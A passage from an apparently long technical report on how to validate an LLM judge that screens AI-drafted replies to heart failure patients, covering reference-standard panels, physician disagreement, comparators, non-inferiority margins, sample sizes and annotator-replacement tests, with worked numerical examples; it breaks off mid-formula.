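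IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a shareholder and director. But an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the company away from the system, images and results until the data were final.

The readers found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of the 819 people with complete results. The software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial deliberately included some higher-risk patients, and adjusting for this gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The targets set in advance were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, although formally the trial only had to rule out values below 75% and 77.5%.

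Forty participants had no completed grading from the reading center. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all forty. This gave a sensitivity of 80.7% and a specificity of 89.8%, and the trial would still have succeeded. Anyone testing a judge can likewise count it as wrong on every draft that the panel fails to label.

Even with a standard this careful, the software's measured sensitivity depended on how disease was defined. The thickness scans showed swelling at the center of the retina in 19 people, but the readers had identified only 6 of those cases from the photographs. Including the scans in the standard lowered the sensitivity from 87.2% to 85.9%. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, warns that different definitions of disease can produce different estimates.

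An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% in an earlier laboratory study. The experts in that study had labeled the same images the software was given, so disease outside the frame could not lower its score. The trial also had better reference photographs and less selective recruitment, so it isn't clear how much of the drop each change caused. The sensible precaution with an AI judge is to give the panel more information than the judge gets. If the heart failure judge gets a medication list and 30 days of weights, the panel should see the whole record.

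The FDA's decision also created requirements for later devices of the same type. According to the agency's summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, manufacturers of such retinal software must test sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values of positive and negative results, with confidence intervals for each. (For IDx-DR, 72.7% of positive results were correct.)

### Outcomes, guidelines and panels

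No instrument can show whether a paragraph of advice is correct in the way that a good enough camera can usually show whether a retina is damaged.

Patient outcomes might serve as the reference standard instead. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator built on the records of 1,414,006 patients. The records showed whether each patient died or had a complication, so the calculator's developers could check every prediction against what happened.

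Advice is harder to check this way because a patient's outcome depends on more than the reply. A woman with swollen ankles may ignore a bad reply, phone the clinic and be fine, or follow perfect advice and still end up in the hospital. A blocked draft has no outcome because nobody received it. Follow-up can still establish some facts, such as whether she was retaining fluid when she wrote, and the FDA's definition allows for it. But a reply has to be right given what was known at the time. If her message contained a warning sign, the reply should have told her to contact a clinician that day, even if the swelling turned out to have come from a sprain.

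With a rubric based on guidelines, the panel answers a narrower question. The heart failure judge's first blocking rule, on same-day contact for warning signs, is an example. A trained nurse can apply it to the text, and when the clinic's list of signs changes, the panel can relabel the affected drafts. But the panel will only find the errors that somebody thought to include in the rubric. If it labels drafts by the judge's own two rules, both the panel and the judge will accept the harmful advice to drink plenty of water, and the test will count their agreement as a success. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that people building a rubric can also narrow it to whatever is easy to label consistently, and they want developers to report which criteria they dropped.

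A panel of clinicians can read the draft as a whole and notice the advice about water, but its members will sometimes disagree. The best standard for the heart failure judge probably combines rules, a panel and follow-up visits. The panel would apply the two rules, then answer an open question about whether anything else in the draft could harm the patient. Follow-up visits would help with a sample of cases where the patient's condition was in doubt. The answers to the open question need to be reported separately, because they measure harms that the judge's intended use doesn't cover rather than its accuracy within that use.

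### How often physicians agree

OpenAI's HealthBench test also comes with physicians' judgments. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of them, in which 186 physicians decided whether a reply met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, the category closest to the heart failure judge's work. At least half of the cases had only two graders, so disagreement often left no majority.

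Most of the disagreement between physicians came from the individual case, and nothing Borgohain and Mariathas measured predicted it well. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Better criteria might not help much either. Which criterion a physician was applying explained 15.8% of the variation in whether replies passed, but at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

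They did find that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, problems a manufacturer can fix. The odds were no higher than usual when medicine had no clear answer. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so giving the panel the full record will help somewhat but won't produce unanimity.

Other studies have found agreement ranging from good to slight. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scoring AI responses agreed with each other 77% of the time on one set of cases and 88% on a set from an emergency room. The best AI judge also reached these levels. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists decided which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. Although the urologists had the same transcripts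 and guidelines, their agreement was only slight to fair. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied the right answers.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used a panel of ten physicians to grade free-text answers by five AI models. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers on average. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.612. The gap between the two measures was widest for the two models that rarely gave a correct answer, because physicians who mark nearly everything wrong will often agree whether or not they notice the same errors. A panel reading heart failure drafts, 98% of which are acceptable, would have a similar problem, because physicians who mark nearly everything acceptable will also often agree.

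### How a good panel makes a good judge look bad

Suppose the panel is very good, catching 90% of the heart failure assistant's unsafe drafts and wrongly labeling 2% of the acceptable ones as unsafe. Two panels with these error rates, making their mistakes independently, would agree on 96% of drafts.

The judge still has its true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%. Assume also that its errors are independent of the panel's, so that among unsafe drafts the panel's misses are no likelier to be the judge's misses, and likewise for false alarms on acceptable drafts. Over 10,000 drafts, rounded to whole numbers:

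| | Panel labels unsafe | Panel labels acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe, judge blocks | 162 | 18 |
| Truly unsafe, judge passes | 18 | 2 |
| Truly acceptable, judge blocks | 10 | 480 |
| Truly acceptable, judge passes | 186 | 9,124 |
| Total | 376 | 9,624 |

A tester who trusts the panel sees 376 unsafe drafts. The judge blocked 162 + 10 = 172 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 172 ÷ 376, or about 46%. In general:

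apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × a + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × b] ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Here p is the share of drafts that are unsafe, Se and Sp are the judge's true sensitivity and specificity, a is the share of unsafe drafts the panel catches, and b is the share of acceptable drafts it mislabels. The figures above give (0.0162 + 0.00098) ÷ (0.018 + 0.0196), or 0.457.

The panel's false alarms cause nearly all of the damage. Of the 376 drafts it labels unsafe, 196 are acceptable. The judge correctly passes 186 of those, but the test counts each one as a miss. If the panel still missed 10% of unsafe drafts but never mislabeled an acceptable one, the judge would score 162 out of 180, which is the correct 90%. The judge's measured specificity hardly changes in either case, and is 94.8% with the original panel.

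The distortion is this large because unsafe drafts are rare. If half the drafts in the test set were unsafe, the same judge and panel would give an apparent sensitivity of 88%. Similarly, in the FDA's example with 220 people, quadrupling the number of people without the condition lowers the positive percent agreement from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test has changed. Adding unsafe drafts to the test set therefore reduces the distortion from the panel's mistakes. But the manufacturer has to find those drafts without using the judge, or it will collect the ones the judge is good at catching.

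*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a way to undo the distortion when the panel's error rates are known and its errors are independent of the judge's. Call the truly unsafe drafts the judge blocked x and the truly acceptable ones y. Before rounding, the judge blocked 171.8 drafts that the panel labeled unsafe and 498.2 that it labeled acceptable, so:

0.90x + 0.02y = 171.8

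0.10x + 0.98y = 498.2

The solution is x = 180 and y = 490. Applying the same reasoning to the panel's total of 376 gives 200 truly unsafe drafts, and 180 is 90% of 200.

The method works in theory, but few manufacturers could measure the panel's error rates precisely enough to use it. If the tester believes that the panel mislabels 1% of acceptable drafts instead of 2%, the corrected sensitivity is 60%, and if the tester believes 3%, it is 200%, which is impossible. The only good way to learn the panel's error rates is to check a sample of its labels against something better, such as a larger panel with the full record and a follow-up visit. That is the second option on the FDA's list.

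### Choosing and running the panel

The reading center for IDx-DR, a retinal system, used three readers. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite another retinal system whose developers used the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. Studies of medical AI judges have been less demanding. In a review of 49 such studies, 13 had no validation by human experts, and the rest used a median of three experts.

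Three clinicians can be enough if their errors are independent. Suppose each one catches 90% of unsafe drafts and mislabels 2% of acceptable ones. A majority vote of the three then catches 97.2% of unsafe drafts and mislabels only about 0.12% of acceptable ones, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be 85%. Calling a draft unsafe if even one clinician objects mislabels almost 6% of acceptable drafts, and the same judge then appears to catch only 27% of unsafe ones. Real panels will do worse if their members tend to make the same mistakes. For example, three clinicians who can't see that the patient takes a diuretic will probably all misread her message in the same way.

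There is little evidence on how graders' qualifications matter. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when grading within their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded, and they describe the test as underpowered. For the heart failure judge, it makes sense to choose nurses and doctors who answer such messages at work, and to have them label a practice set first. This would show who flags too many acceptable drafts, the error that distorts the score most.

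Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians label the cases separately at first, without seeing each other's ratings or the judge's score. Seeing the judge's score is the greater risk, because a clinician who knows the judge passed a draft may pass it too, and their agreement is then not evidence that the judge was right. In a mammography study they cite, incorrect suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

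How to handle a split panel depends on whether the disagreement reflects an error or a defensible difference of opinion, a distinction Abou Mrad and colleagues make. If two clinicians disagree about whether a draft changed a dose without a clinician's order, one has misread something, and the panel should settle it. But clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is reassuring enough. That split is useful information, and the manufacturer can claim only that the judge's verdicts fall within the range of the clinicians'.

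For matters of fact, another rater can often settle a disagreement. In the German study, one additional rating settled 2,537 of the 2,770 answers that had no agreed label (91.6%), though an agreed label can still be wrong. Calling in another clinician when panel members disagree with each other doesn't depend on the judge's verdict, unlike rechecking cases where the panel disagrees with the judge.

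The manufacturer should keep the original labels and report results separately for unanimous and split cases. The split cases should stay in, even though they are difficult and their labels are doubtful. The FDA warns that removing difficult cases makes a test appear to perform better in use than it does, and leaving the split cases out of HealthBench would remove more than a fifth of the material.

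### Labels that share the judge's errors

Independent errors made the heart failure judge look worse than it is, but errors it shares with the panel can make it look better. Suppose the manufacturer tuned the judge on thousands of the panel's earlier labels, and the judge learned the panel's habitual mistakes along with its medical knowledge. It now misses the same 20 unsafe drafts that the panel misses, and its 490 false alarms include all 196 acceptable drafts that the panel mislabels. The judge therefore blocks all 376 drafts that the panel labels unsafe and scores 100% for sensitivity, although its true sensitivity is still 90%, as it was when it scored 46%.

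A related model can do more harm when it supplies the labels. With the newer version of the generator, the judge catches only 150 of 300 unsafe drafts. If a model from the judge's own family labels the drafts, misses the same 150 that the judge misses and makes no other errors, the judge's measured sensitivity is again 100%, but this time its true sensitivity is 50%.

In its 2007 guidance, the FDA considers it inappropriate to compare a new test with any procedure that uses the new test's own results, which is the most direct form of circularity. It wants a panel to construct its standard independently of those results. Similarly, for LLM judges, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) ranks a reference standard created by experts above having experts rate outputs directly or review them afterward, because the standard provides an independent point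 of comparison. In practice, one panel should label the cases used for tuning, and a different panel, preferably from other clinics, should label those used for testing. The second panel should finish before anyone runs the judge on its cases.

Human panels are expensive, so manufacturers will want a language model to label at least some of the test cases. According to Innolitics, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes adjudicators who are independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model, and adds that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM." Like the rest of the paper, this idea is under consultation.

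Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, takes the sentence to mean that the agency would accept an independent, qualified model as an adjudicator. It suggests having people label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and training a model to label the rest. In a 2024 proposal to the FDA, it described engineers and radiologists auditing such a model and accepting more than 95% of its grades. That bar would be far too low for the heart failure drafts, because a model that called every draft acceptable would be right 98% of the time.

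According to Innolitics, the FDA's idea of independence concerns who built or controls the adjudicator. The arithmetic above depends instead on whether the adjudicator and the judge make the same mistakes, which can happen even when the adjudicator is a model from an unrelated company. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite evidence that judges from different model families share errors. They also cite an evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system in which AI judges agreed with each other more than with physicians.

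A regulator could ask the manufacturer to measure how often the judge and the adjudicator miss the same unsafe drafts. Clinicians would label a random sample of drafts, plus enough known unsafe drafts to bring the number of unsafe ones to 200, without seeing either model's verdict. If each model misses 10% of unsafe drafts and their errors are independent, both should miss about two of the 200. If both miss 15, the manufacturer needs a different adjudicator.

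## Choosing what the judge must match or beat: the comparator

Suppose the labels are sound and the heart failure judge blocks 90% of unsafe drafts. Whether that is good enough depends on what the clinic would do without the judge. That alternative is the comparator, which could be a nurse, a set of rules, an older judge or no check at all. Evaluators score both the judge and the comparator against the reference standard, which supplies the right answers.

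### Predicates and comparators

Manufacturers can also confuse the comparator with the predicate, the older device to which a 510(k) submission compares the new one. The National Academies explain that this route depends on substantial equivalence. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or different technology that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes how the agency evaluates substantial equivalence.

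A comparator is part of a study and works on the same cases as the new device. UpDoc, the insulin product, had a predicate but no clinical study, and so no clinical comparator. IDx-DR, the retinal system, had no predicate, and its trial measured it against numerical targets instead of another reader. A judge's place on the FDA's proposed risk grid does not by itself determine whether a predicate is available, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out.

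A manufacturer that chooses an older judge as its predicate will probably want to use that judge as the comparator too. The comparison would then share a well-known weakness of the 510(k) route.

### Chains of predicates

Each new device has to be about as good as the one before it. If each is slightly worse, the losses add up, and no single comparison reveals them. Emerging Health (2021) traced 532 orthopedic devices that the FDA cleared in 2020. Their makers claimed equivalence to more than 1,800 earlier devices (predicates), which had themselves relied on more than 6,100 predicates.

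Two studies in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* examined whether poor predicates lead to recalls. In one, according to MedTech Dive, a new device was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall, the most serious kind, if its predicate also had one. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices* reports that 44.1% of the 127 recalled devices in that study had a predicate with a Class I recall.

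The other study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, covered devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. Devices that cited more predicates were recalled more often, with the probability of a recall 1.25 percentage points higher for an increase of one standard deviation in the number of predicates. Devices whose newest predicate was older were recalled slightly less often, perhaps because there had been more time to discover the predicate's faults.

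This is decent evidence that faults pass from one device to the next, but it doesn't show that devices get steadily worse along a chain. A device can inherit a fault from its predicate without adding a new one, and some types of device may be recalled more often than others. Recalled predicates also can't explain most recalls. RAPS (2023) reported that about 11% of the 35,176 devices in the larger study had a Class I or II recall, and that only 6.1% of those recalled devices had cited a recalled predicate.

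An article on FDA Law Blog defends the route, arguing that comparison with a predicate has worked well for the broad range of moderate-risk devices. The FDA had trouble finding a clear answer in its own data on reported injuries and malfunctions. In FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR) Rate in 510(k) Cleared Devices Using Multiple Predicates*, three devices strongly influenced the average, and most reports lacked the information needed to match them to a particular clearance.

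In September 2023 the FDA nevertheless published draft guidance on choosing better predicates. It recommends, among other things, avoiding predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The agency said these recommendations would not change the legal test for equivalence.

### Five comparators for a judge

The table compares the heart failure judge with some alternatives on the same 10,000 drafts. The figures for the judge, the rules and the nurse are all invented.

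| | Unsafe drafts sent to patients | Acceptable drafts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 200 | 0 |
| Blocking 670 drafts at random | about 187 | about 657 |
| Fixed rules | 60 | 490 |
| A nurse who reads every draft | 20 | 196 |
| The judge | 20 | 490 |

Having **no judge** is an easy comparator to beat, because even blocking replies at random stops 13 unsafe ones. It is still the relevant comparator if the clinic would otherwise send every draft unread, but measuring the effect on patients requires a randomized comparison with and without the judge.

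Comparing the judge with **random choice** shows whether its verdicts contain any information. This comparison is most useful for a ranker. If 2% of drafts are unsafe, picking one of four at random gives a safe reply 98% of the time, so a ranker whose choices are safe 98% of the time does no better than chance. The ranker and the random picks have to use the same candidates, because a different batch might be easier.

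**Fixed rules**, such as sending a case to the nurse whenever a message mentions swelling, cost little to run, are predictable, and can be read by anyone. At the same number of false alarms, the judge in the table catches 40 more unsafe drafts than the rules do. If it caught no more, the clinic should use the rules. The rules miss 60 unsafe drafts, and the manufacturer should also report how many of those the judge catches. If it catches 45, using both would let only 15 through, but the clinic would get the false alarms from both.

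Only a comparison with a **human reviewer** can support a claim that the judge can replace human review. The nurse in the study should have the same information and workload as in the clinic, because that is the nurse the judge would replace. In the table, the judge blocks as many unsafe drafts as the nurse does, but it also blocks 294 more acceptable ones. A study that compared only sensitivity would miss this difference, and a judge that blocked every draft would do at least as well as any nurse on that measure.

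The **previous judge** is the easiest comparator to use for an update, but also the most exposed to the problem with predicate chains. If each update may be up to 5 points less sensitive than the version before, a judge that started at 90% sensitivity could fall to 70% after four updates while passing every comparison. It would then let through 60 unsafe replies per 10,000 instead of 20. Also comparing each update with the original judge, or with a fixed minimum, limits the total loss.

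If the old judge catches only half of a new generator's unsafe drafts, an updated judge can match that rate and still be a poor filter.

### The median clinician

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggested comparing many generative devices with either a panel of qualified clinicians, whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The device might then have to perform at least as well as the reference clinician on the same task. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) adds that the agency left open whether that clinician should be a generalist or a specialist. If a device works alongside a clinician, the FDA might assess the two as a team.

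These ideas are still under consultation. Covington doesn't expect a separate evidentiary standard for generative devices, so comparison with the median clinician would be one way to meet the existing standard of reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

The panel is a much higher standard than the median clinician. The heart failure judge would match a single clinician who catches 90% of unsafe drafts, and both would let through 20 unsafe drafts per 10,000. A majority vote of three such clinicians would let through about 6 if their errors were independent.

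The panel also can't serve as both comparator and reference standard. If its consensus supplies the labels, it scores 100% by definition and no judge can beat it. A manufacturer that wants to compare its judge with a panel needs a separate source of correct answers.

The case for using the median clinician as the comparator is that patients don't get perfect care now. A regulator that demanded perfection could reject a judge that was better than the review that patients currently get. Perfection is also hard to define when physicians disagree on more than a fifth of the cases in a test like HealthBench.

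One objection to using the median clinician as the bar is that half of all clinicians are better. If a clinic replaced excellent heart failure nurses with a judge that only just met the bar, its patients would be worse off. Another is that a judge will repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, even if its average sensitivity equals a nurse's. By contrast, if one nurse doesn't recognize tight shoes as a sign of swelling, a colleague on the next shift may. DHInsights also says it is unclear how the bar would fit with legal liability for harm.

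The American College of Radiology (ACR) had instead asked the FDA's advisory committee for comparisons with reference standards validated by experts, along with measurements of how often devices hallucinate in real clinical settings and how consistent they are across similar cases. A regulator can require these as well as a comparison with clinicians, and probably should, because showing that a judge is as good as the median nurse doesn't show how many unsafe replies the median nurse lets through.

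If a judge replaces a nurse's review, matching the median clinician seems a reasonable minimum, as long as the regulator also sets an absolute limit on the most dangerous errors. If nobody reviewed drafts before, it is more informative to compare the judge with having no judge and with fixed rules.

### Non-inferiority and the margin

A non-inferiority study tests whether a judge is worse than a nurse by no more than a fixed margin. The margin is needed because every finite test leaves some uncertainty, so no study can prove that the judge is exactly as good as the nurse. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the judge succeeds if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity (judge minus nurse) lies above −5 points.

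Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence. Suppose the judge catches 17 of 20 unsafe drafts and the nurse catches 18, and they disagree on three drafts. The difference is nowhere near statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from the judge being roughly 22 percentage points worse than the nurse to 12 points better. If "no significant difference" counted as success, a manufacturer would be most likely to succeed by running the smallest study it could.

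Garcia and Badano left the margin open in their radiology example. To justify a margin clinically, a manufacturer would start by converting percentage points into patients. If 200 of every 10,000 drafts are unsafe, a loss of 5 points means 10 more unsafe replies. A clinic that handles 1,000 messages a day would send one more unsafe reply every day, or 365 a year. If one in 20 of those led to a hospital stay that a correct reply would have prevented, about 18 more patients a year would be hospitalized. The manufacturer would have to argue that faster replies or freed nursing time justify that harm, and clinicians and patients should have a say in the decision.

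A five-point difference can also mean a large relative increase in missed unsafe drafts. If a nurse misses 10% of them, a judge that is 5 points worse misses 15%, which is 50% more.

The margin has to be based on the number of patients harmed. The statistical rule used in drug trials doesn't help much here. When researchers compare a new drug with an established one, the margin has to be smaller than the established drug's benefit over a placebo, and researchers often require the new drug to preserve at least half of that benefit. If a nurse catches 90% of unsafe drafts that would otherwise go out unreviewed, preserving half of that benefit would allow the judge to miss up to 55% of unsafe drafts, which no clinic should accept.

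The judge needs a margin for specificity too, and perhaps a tighter one for the worst errors, such as failing to send a patient with a warning sign to a clinician. The manufacturer should set all these margins before it sees any results.

### How many drafts the study needs

The FDA's discussion paper asks how to set sample sizes for tests of generative devices in clinical settings, according to Innolitics, which suggests sizing them like existing studies of sensitivity and specificity. For a judge and a nurse who assess the same drafts, and who are in truth equally sensitive, a standard approximation is:

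number of unsafe drafts = (z₁ + z₂)² × discordance ÷ margin²

Discordance is the share of unsafe drafts that the judge or the comparator blocks but the other passes. If discordance is 12% and both have 90% sensitivity, both catch the same 84% of unsafe drafts, both miss the same 4%, and each catches 6% that the other misses.

With z₁ = 1.96, a judge that is really 5 points worse than the comparator has at most a 2.5% chance of being accepted. With z₂ = 0.84, the study has an 80% chance of success (its power) if the judge and comparator really are equal. The study therefore needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.12 ÷ 0.05² = 376.3, rounded up to 377 unsafe drafts. If 2% of drafts are unsafe, that takes about 18,850 naturally sampled drafts.

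The clinic would produce that many drafts in 19 days, but a panel of three would need to label every one because nobody knows in advance which 377 are unsafe. At a minute per draft for each reader, the panel would need more than 940 hours in total, and the nurse who serves as comparator would need another 314.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Unsafe drafts | Drafts sampled at 2% |
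|---|---|---|
| As above | 377 | 18,850 |
| Independent errors, so 18% discordance | about 565 | about 28,000 |
| Margin of 3 points instead of 5 | about 1,050 | about 52,000 |
| Judge really 2 points worse than the nurse | about 1,040 | about 52,000 |

The last row shows why manufacturers need to be realistic about their judge's performance. A judge that is 2 points worse than the comparator is within the margin, but a study with 377 unsafe drafts would probably fail to show that it is.

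Adding known unsafe drafts to the sample would greatly reduce the amount of reading needed. But a nurse who notices that half the drafts are dangerous will probably read more suspiciously than she would at work, so the comparison may no longer reflect her normal performance.

### Studies with several readers

The calculation above compares the judge with one nurse. If she is unusually careless, the judge will look good, and testing it on more drafts won't correct for that.

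Radiology researchers deal with this by having several readers assess the same cases. In the simplest design, every reader and the AI system assess every case. The analysis then accounts for chance variation in both the cases included and the readers recruited. To save work, researchers can split the readers into groups and give each group its own share of the cases.

The number of readers can matter more than the number of cases. If five nurses have true sensitivities of 80%, 86%, 90%, 94% and 97%, their average is 89.4%, but as an estimate for nurses in general it is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, even if each nurse has read a million drafts. Five readers are therefore too few to test a margin of 5 points. With 20 nurses who vary as much, the uncertainty falls to about 3 points. The median is no easier to estimate, so a regulator that adopts the median-clinician bar also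 has to decide how many clinicians to test.

The intended use should determine what the readers do. If the judge will filter drafts alone, nurses assess the drafts without help and researchers compare their verdicts with the judge's. If the judge will sort drafts for a nurse, each nurse reads the drafts both with and without its help, some weeks apart so that she forgets the cases. Half of the nurses should start with the judge's help and half without it. Otherwise, practice or fatigue could look like an effect of the judge.

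### The Alternative Annotator Test

Researchers who study language models have developed a much cheaper test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide whether a model can replace the people who label data:

1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100, and so does the model.
2. The researchers set one person aside and check, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both.
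3. They test whether the model's share of wins and ties is higher than the person's share minus a margin.
4. They repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on color features but struggled with shape.

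The margin reflects the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd-workers and 0.2 for experts, because experts are expensive and more reliable. For a medical filter this is backwards, since it gives the model more leeway when the people it replaces are better. Calderon and colleagues also accept other margins if researchers can justify them, including by the consequences of mistakes, and they suggest that high-stakes fields could require the model to win against more than half of the people it is compared with.

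A bigger problem is that when unsafe drafts are rare, a judge that never blocks anything can pass the test. Suppose three nurses each catch 90% of unsafe drafts and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable ones. Of 100 ordinary drafts, about two are unsafe, and the useless judge loses on those. It wins about as often, when a nurse wrongly flags an acceptable draft, and ties on nearly all the rest, so it would normally pass against all three nurses. It would even rank above the real heart failure judge, which raises more false alarms. The useless judge would match or beat a randomly chosen nurse on 98.5% of drafts, compared with 95.2% for the real one.

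Calderon and colleagues recognize the problem of unbalanced labels and propose giving more weight to rare ones. That helps, but two unsafe drafts provide little information however heavily they are weighted.

A newer version of the test is better at rejecting the useless judge. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much the agreement changes. The same people don't have to label every item. The measure of agreement corrects for chance, and by default the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. With the same three nurses and a large sample, the useless judge would lower agreement from 0.42 to 0.20 and fail, since the largest drop allowed is 0.06. But the real heart failure judge would lower it to 0.33 and fail too, mostly because of its false alarms. A single agreement score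 can't show that the judge's sensitivity is as good as the nurses'.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With step-by-step prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. On one set of images that had established right answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

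These tests are better suited to choosing a model to help label test cases than to approving a filter. A manufacturer could use one to decide whether to give a model one of the three places on a labeling panel. But Omar and colleagues warn that their test can't detect errors the model shares with the human labelers.

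## Testing the judge on single outputs

In a bench test, the judge gives verdicts on stored drafts, and no patient takes part. The test measures how often the judge is wrong about individual drafts, which is the minimum a regulator needs to know before the judge is used on live advice.

### Freezing the judge and hiding the cases

The manufacturer first freezes everything that can change a verdict, including the model version, the prompt, the rubric, the cut-off score, and the software that fetches the patient's weights and medication list. Freezing a judge is harder than freezing a scanner because most judges run on another company's model. According to *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, vendors often update their models without notice, and some no longer let customers control basic settings. The review recommends that developers record the exact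 model version, access dates and settings. It found that 40% of studies did not report their prompts, so nobody else could rebuild those judges.

Someone other than the manufacturer should hold the test cases, which ideally come from clinics that supplied none of the data used to tune the judge. If a weak judge has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer who tries 20 equally weak versions of the prompt has a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming their errors are independent. With a sequestered test set, the manufacturer submits one frozen judge and gets back only the totals, and a second attempt requires new cases.

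The manufacturer also has to commit to acceptance criteria before seeing any results. For the heart failure judge, these might be a minimum sensitivity, a maximum share of good drafts blocked, a separate limit on the most dangerous misses, and a minimum for each patient group. The criteria should also cover cases where the judge returns no verdict or one the software can't read. If the product would send a draft despite an unreadable verdict, the test should count such a verdict on an unsafe draft as a miss.

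A high rank on a public benchmark is no substitute for testing a judge on the task it will perform. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one benchmark and twentieth on another. If ranks change that much between general benchmarks, they are weak evidence of how well a judge will perform on messages from heart failure patients.

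### What overall agreement hides

The heart failure judge gives the right verdict on 94.9% of its 10,000 drafts. A laxer judge that blocked only 100 of the 200 unsafe drafts, along with 50 acceptable ones, would be right on 98.5%.

More sophisticated measures don't fix this. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.40 for the heart failure judge and 0.56 for the laxer one. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of blocks that are correct, is 0.41 and 0.57 respectively. Both measures still favor the judge that lets through 100 unsafe replies instead of 20, because it raises fewer false alarms.

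Correlation doesn't detect a judge that is consistently too lenient. If a judge scores every draft exactly one point higher than clinicians do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs, but at the clinicians' cut-off it will pass drafts that they would block.

Published figures vary a lot by measure. Among the medical studies that Li and colleagues compared, the median was 0.83 for simple agreement, 0.78 for kappa and 0.69 for correlation, though the studies reporting each measure differed. In one study, agreement was 0.80 but kappa was only 0.59. In another, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

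Norman and colleagues found that simple agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with agreement of 0.849. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the agreement figures leave out pairs that people called a tie. With two equally common labels, correcting for chance would lower 0.849 only to about 0.70.

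Even sensitivity treats all misses alike. The invented judges below both miss 20 of 200 unsafe drafts, so both have 90% sensitivity:

| Worst likely harm | Unsafe drafts | Missed by judge A | Missed by judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 18 | 2 |
| Moderate | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Severe | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| Death | 10 | 0 | 6 |

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) graded 259 bad clinical suggestions on a four-level World Health Organization severity scale. No clinic should treat the four levels as equivalent. A second clinician independently graded 114 of the suggestions and agreed with the first on 78.1% of them. Where they disagreed, the study used the more severe grade, which is a sensible rule for a judge's test set too.

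The manufacturer should break down results by patient group in the same way. One method is to keep the clinical facts the same and change the writer, for example by rewriting the message about swollen ankles in Spanish or in a learner's hesitant English. Li and colleagues cite a study in which judges did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.

### How many unsafe drafts the test needs

Judge A caught all 10 drafts that could have led to a death. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that misses a quarter of such drafts would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 10.

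If the test allows no misses, the number of unsafe drafts it needs comes from a short formula:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

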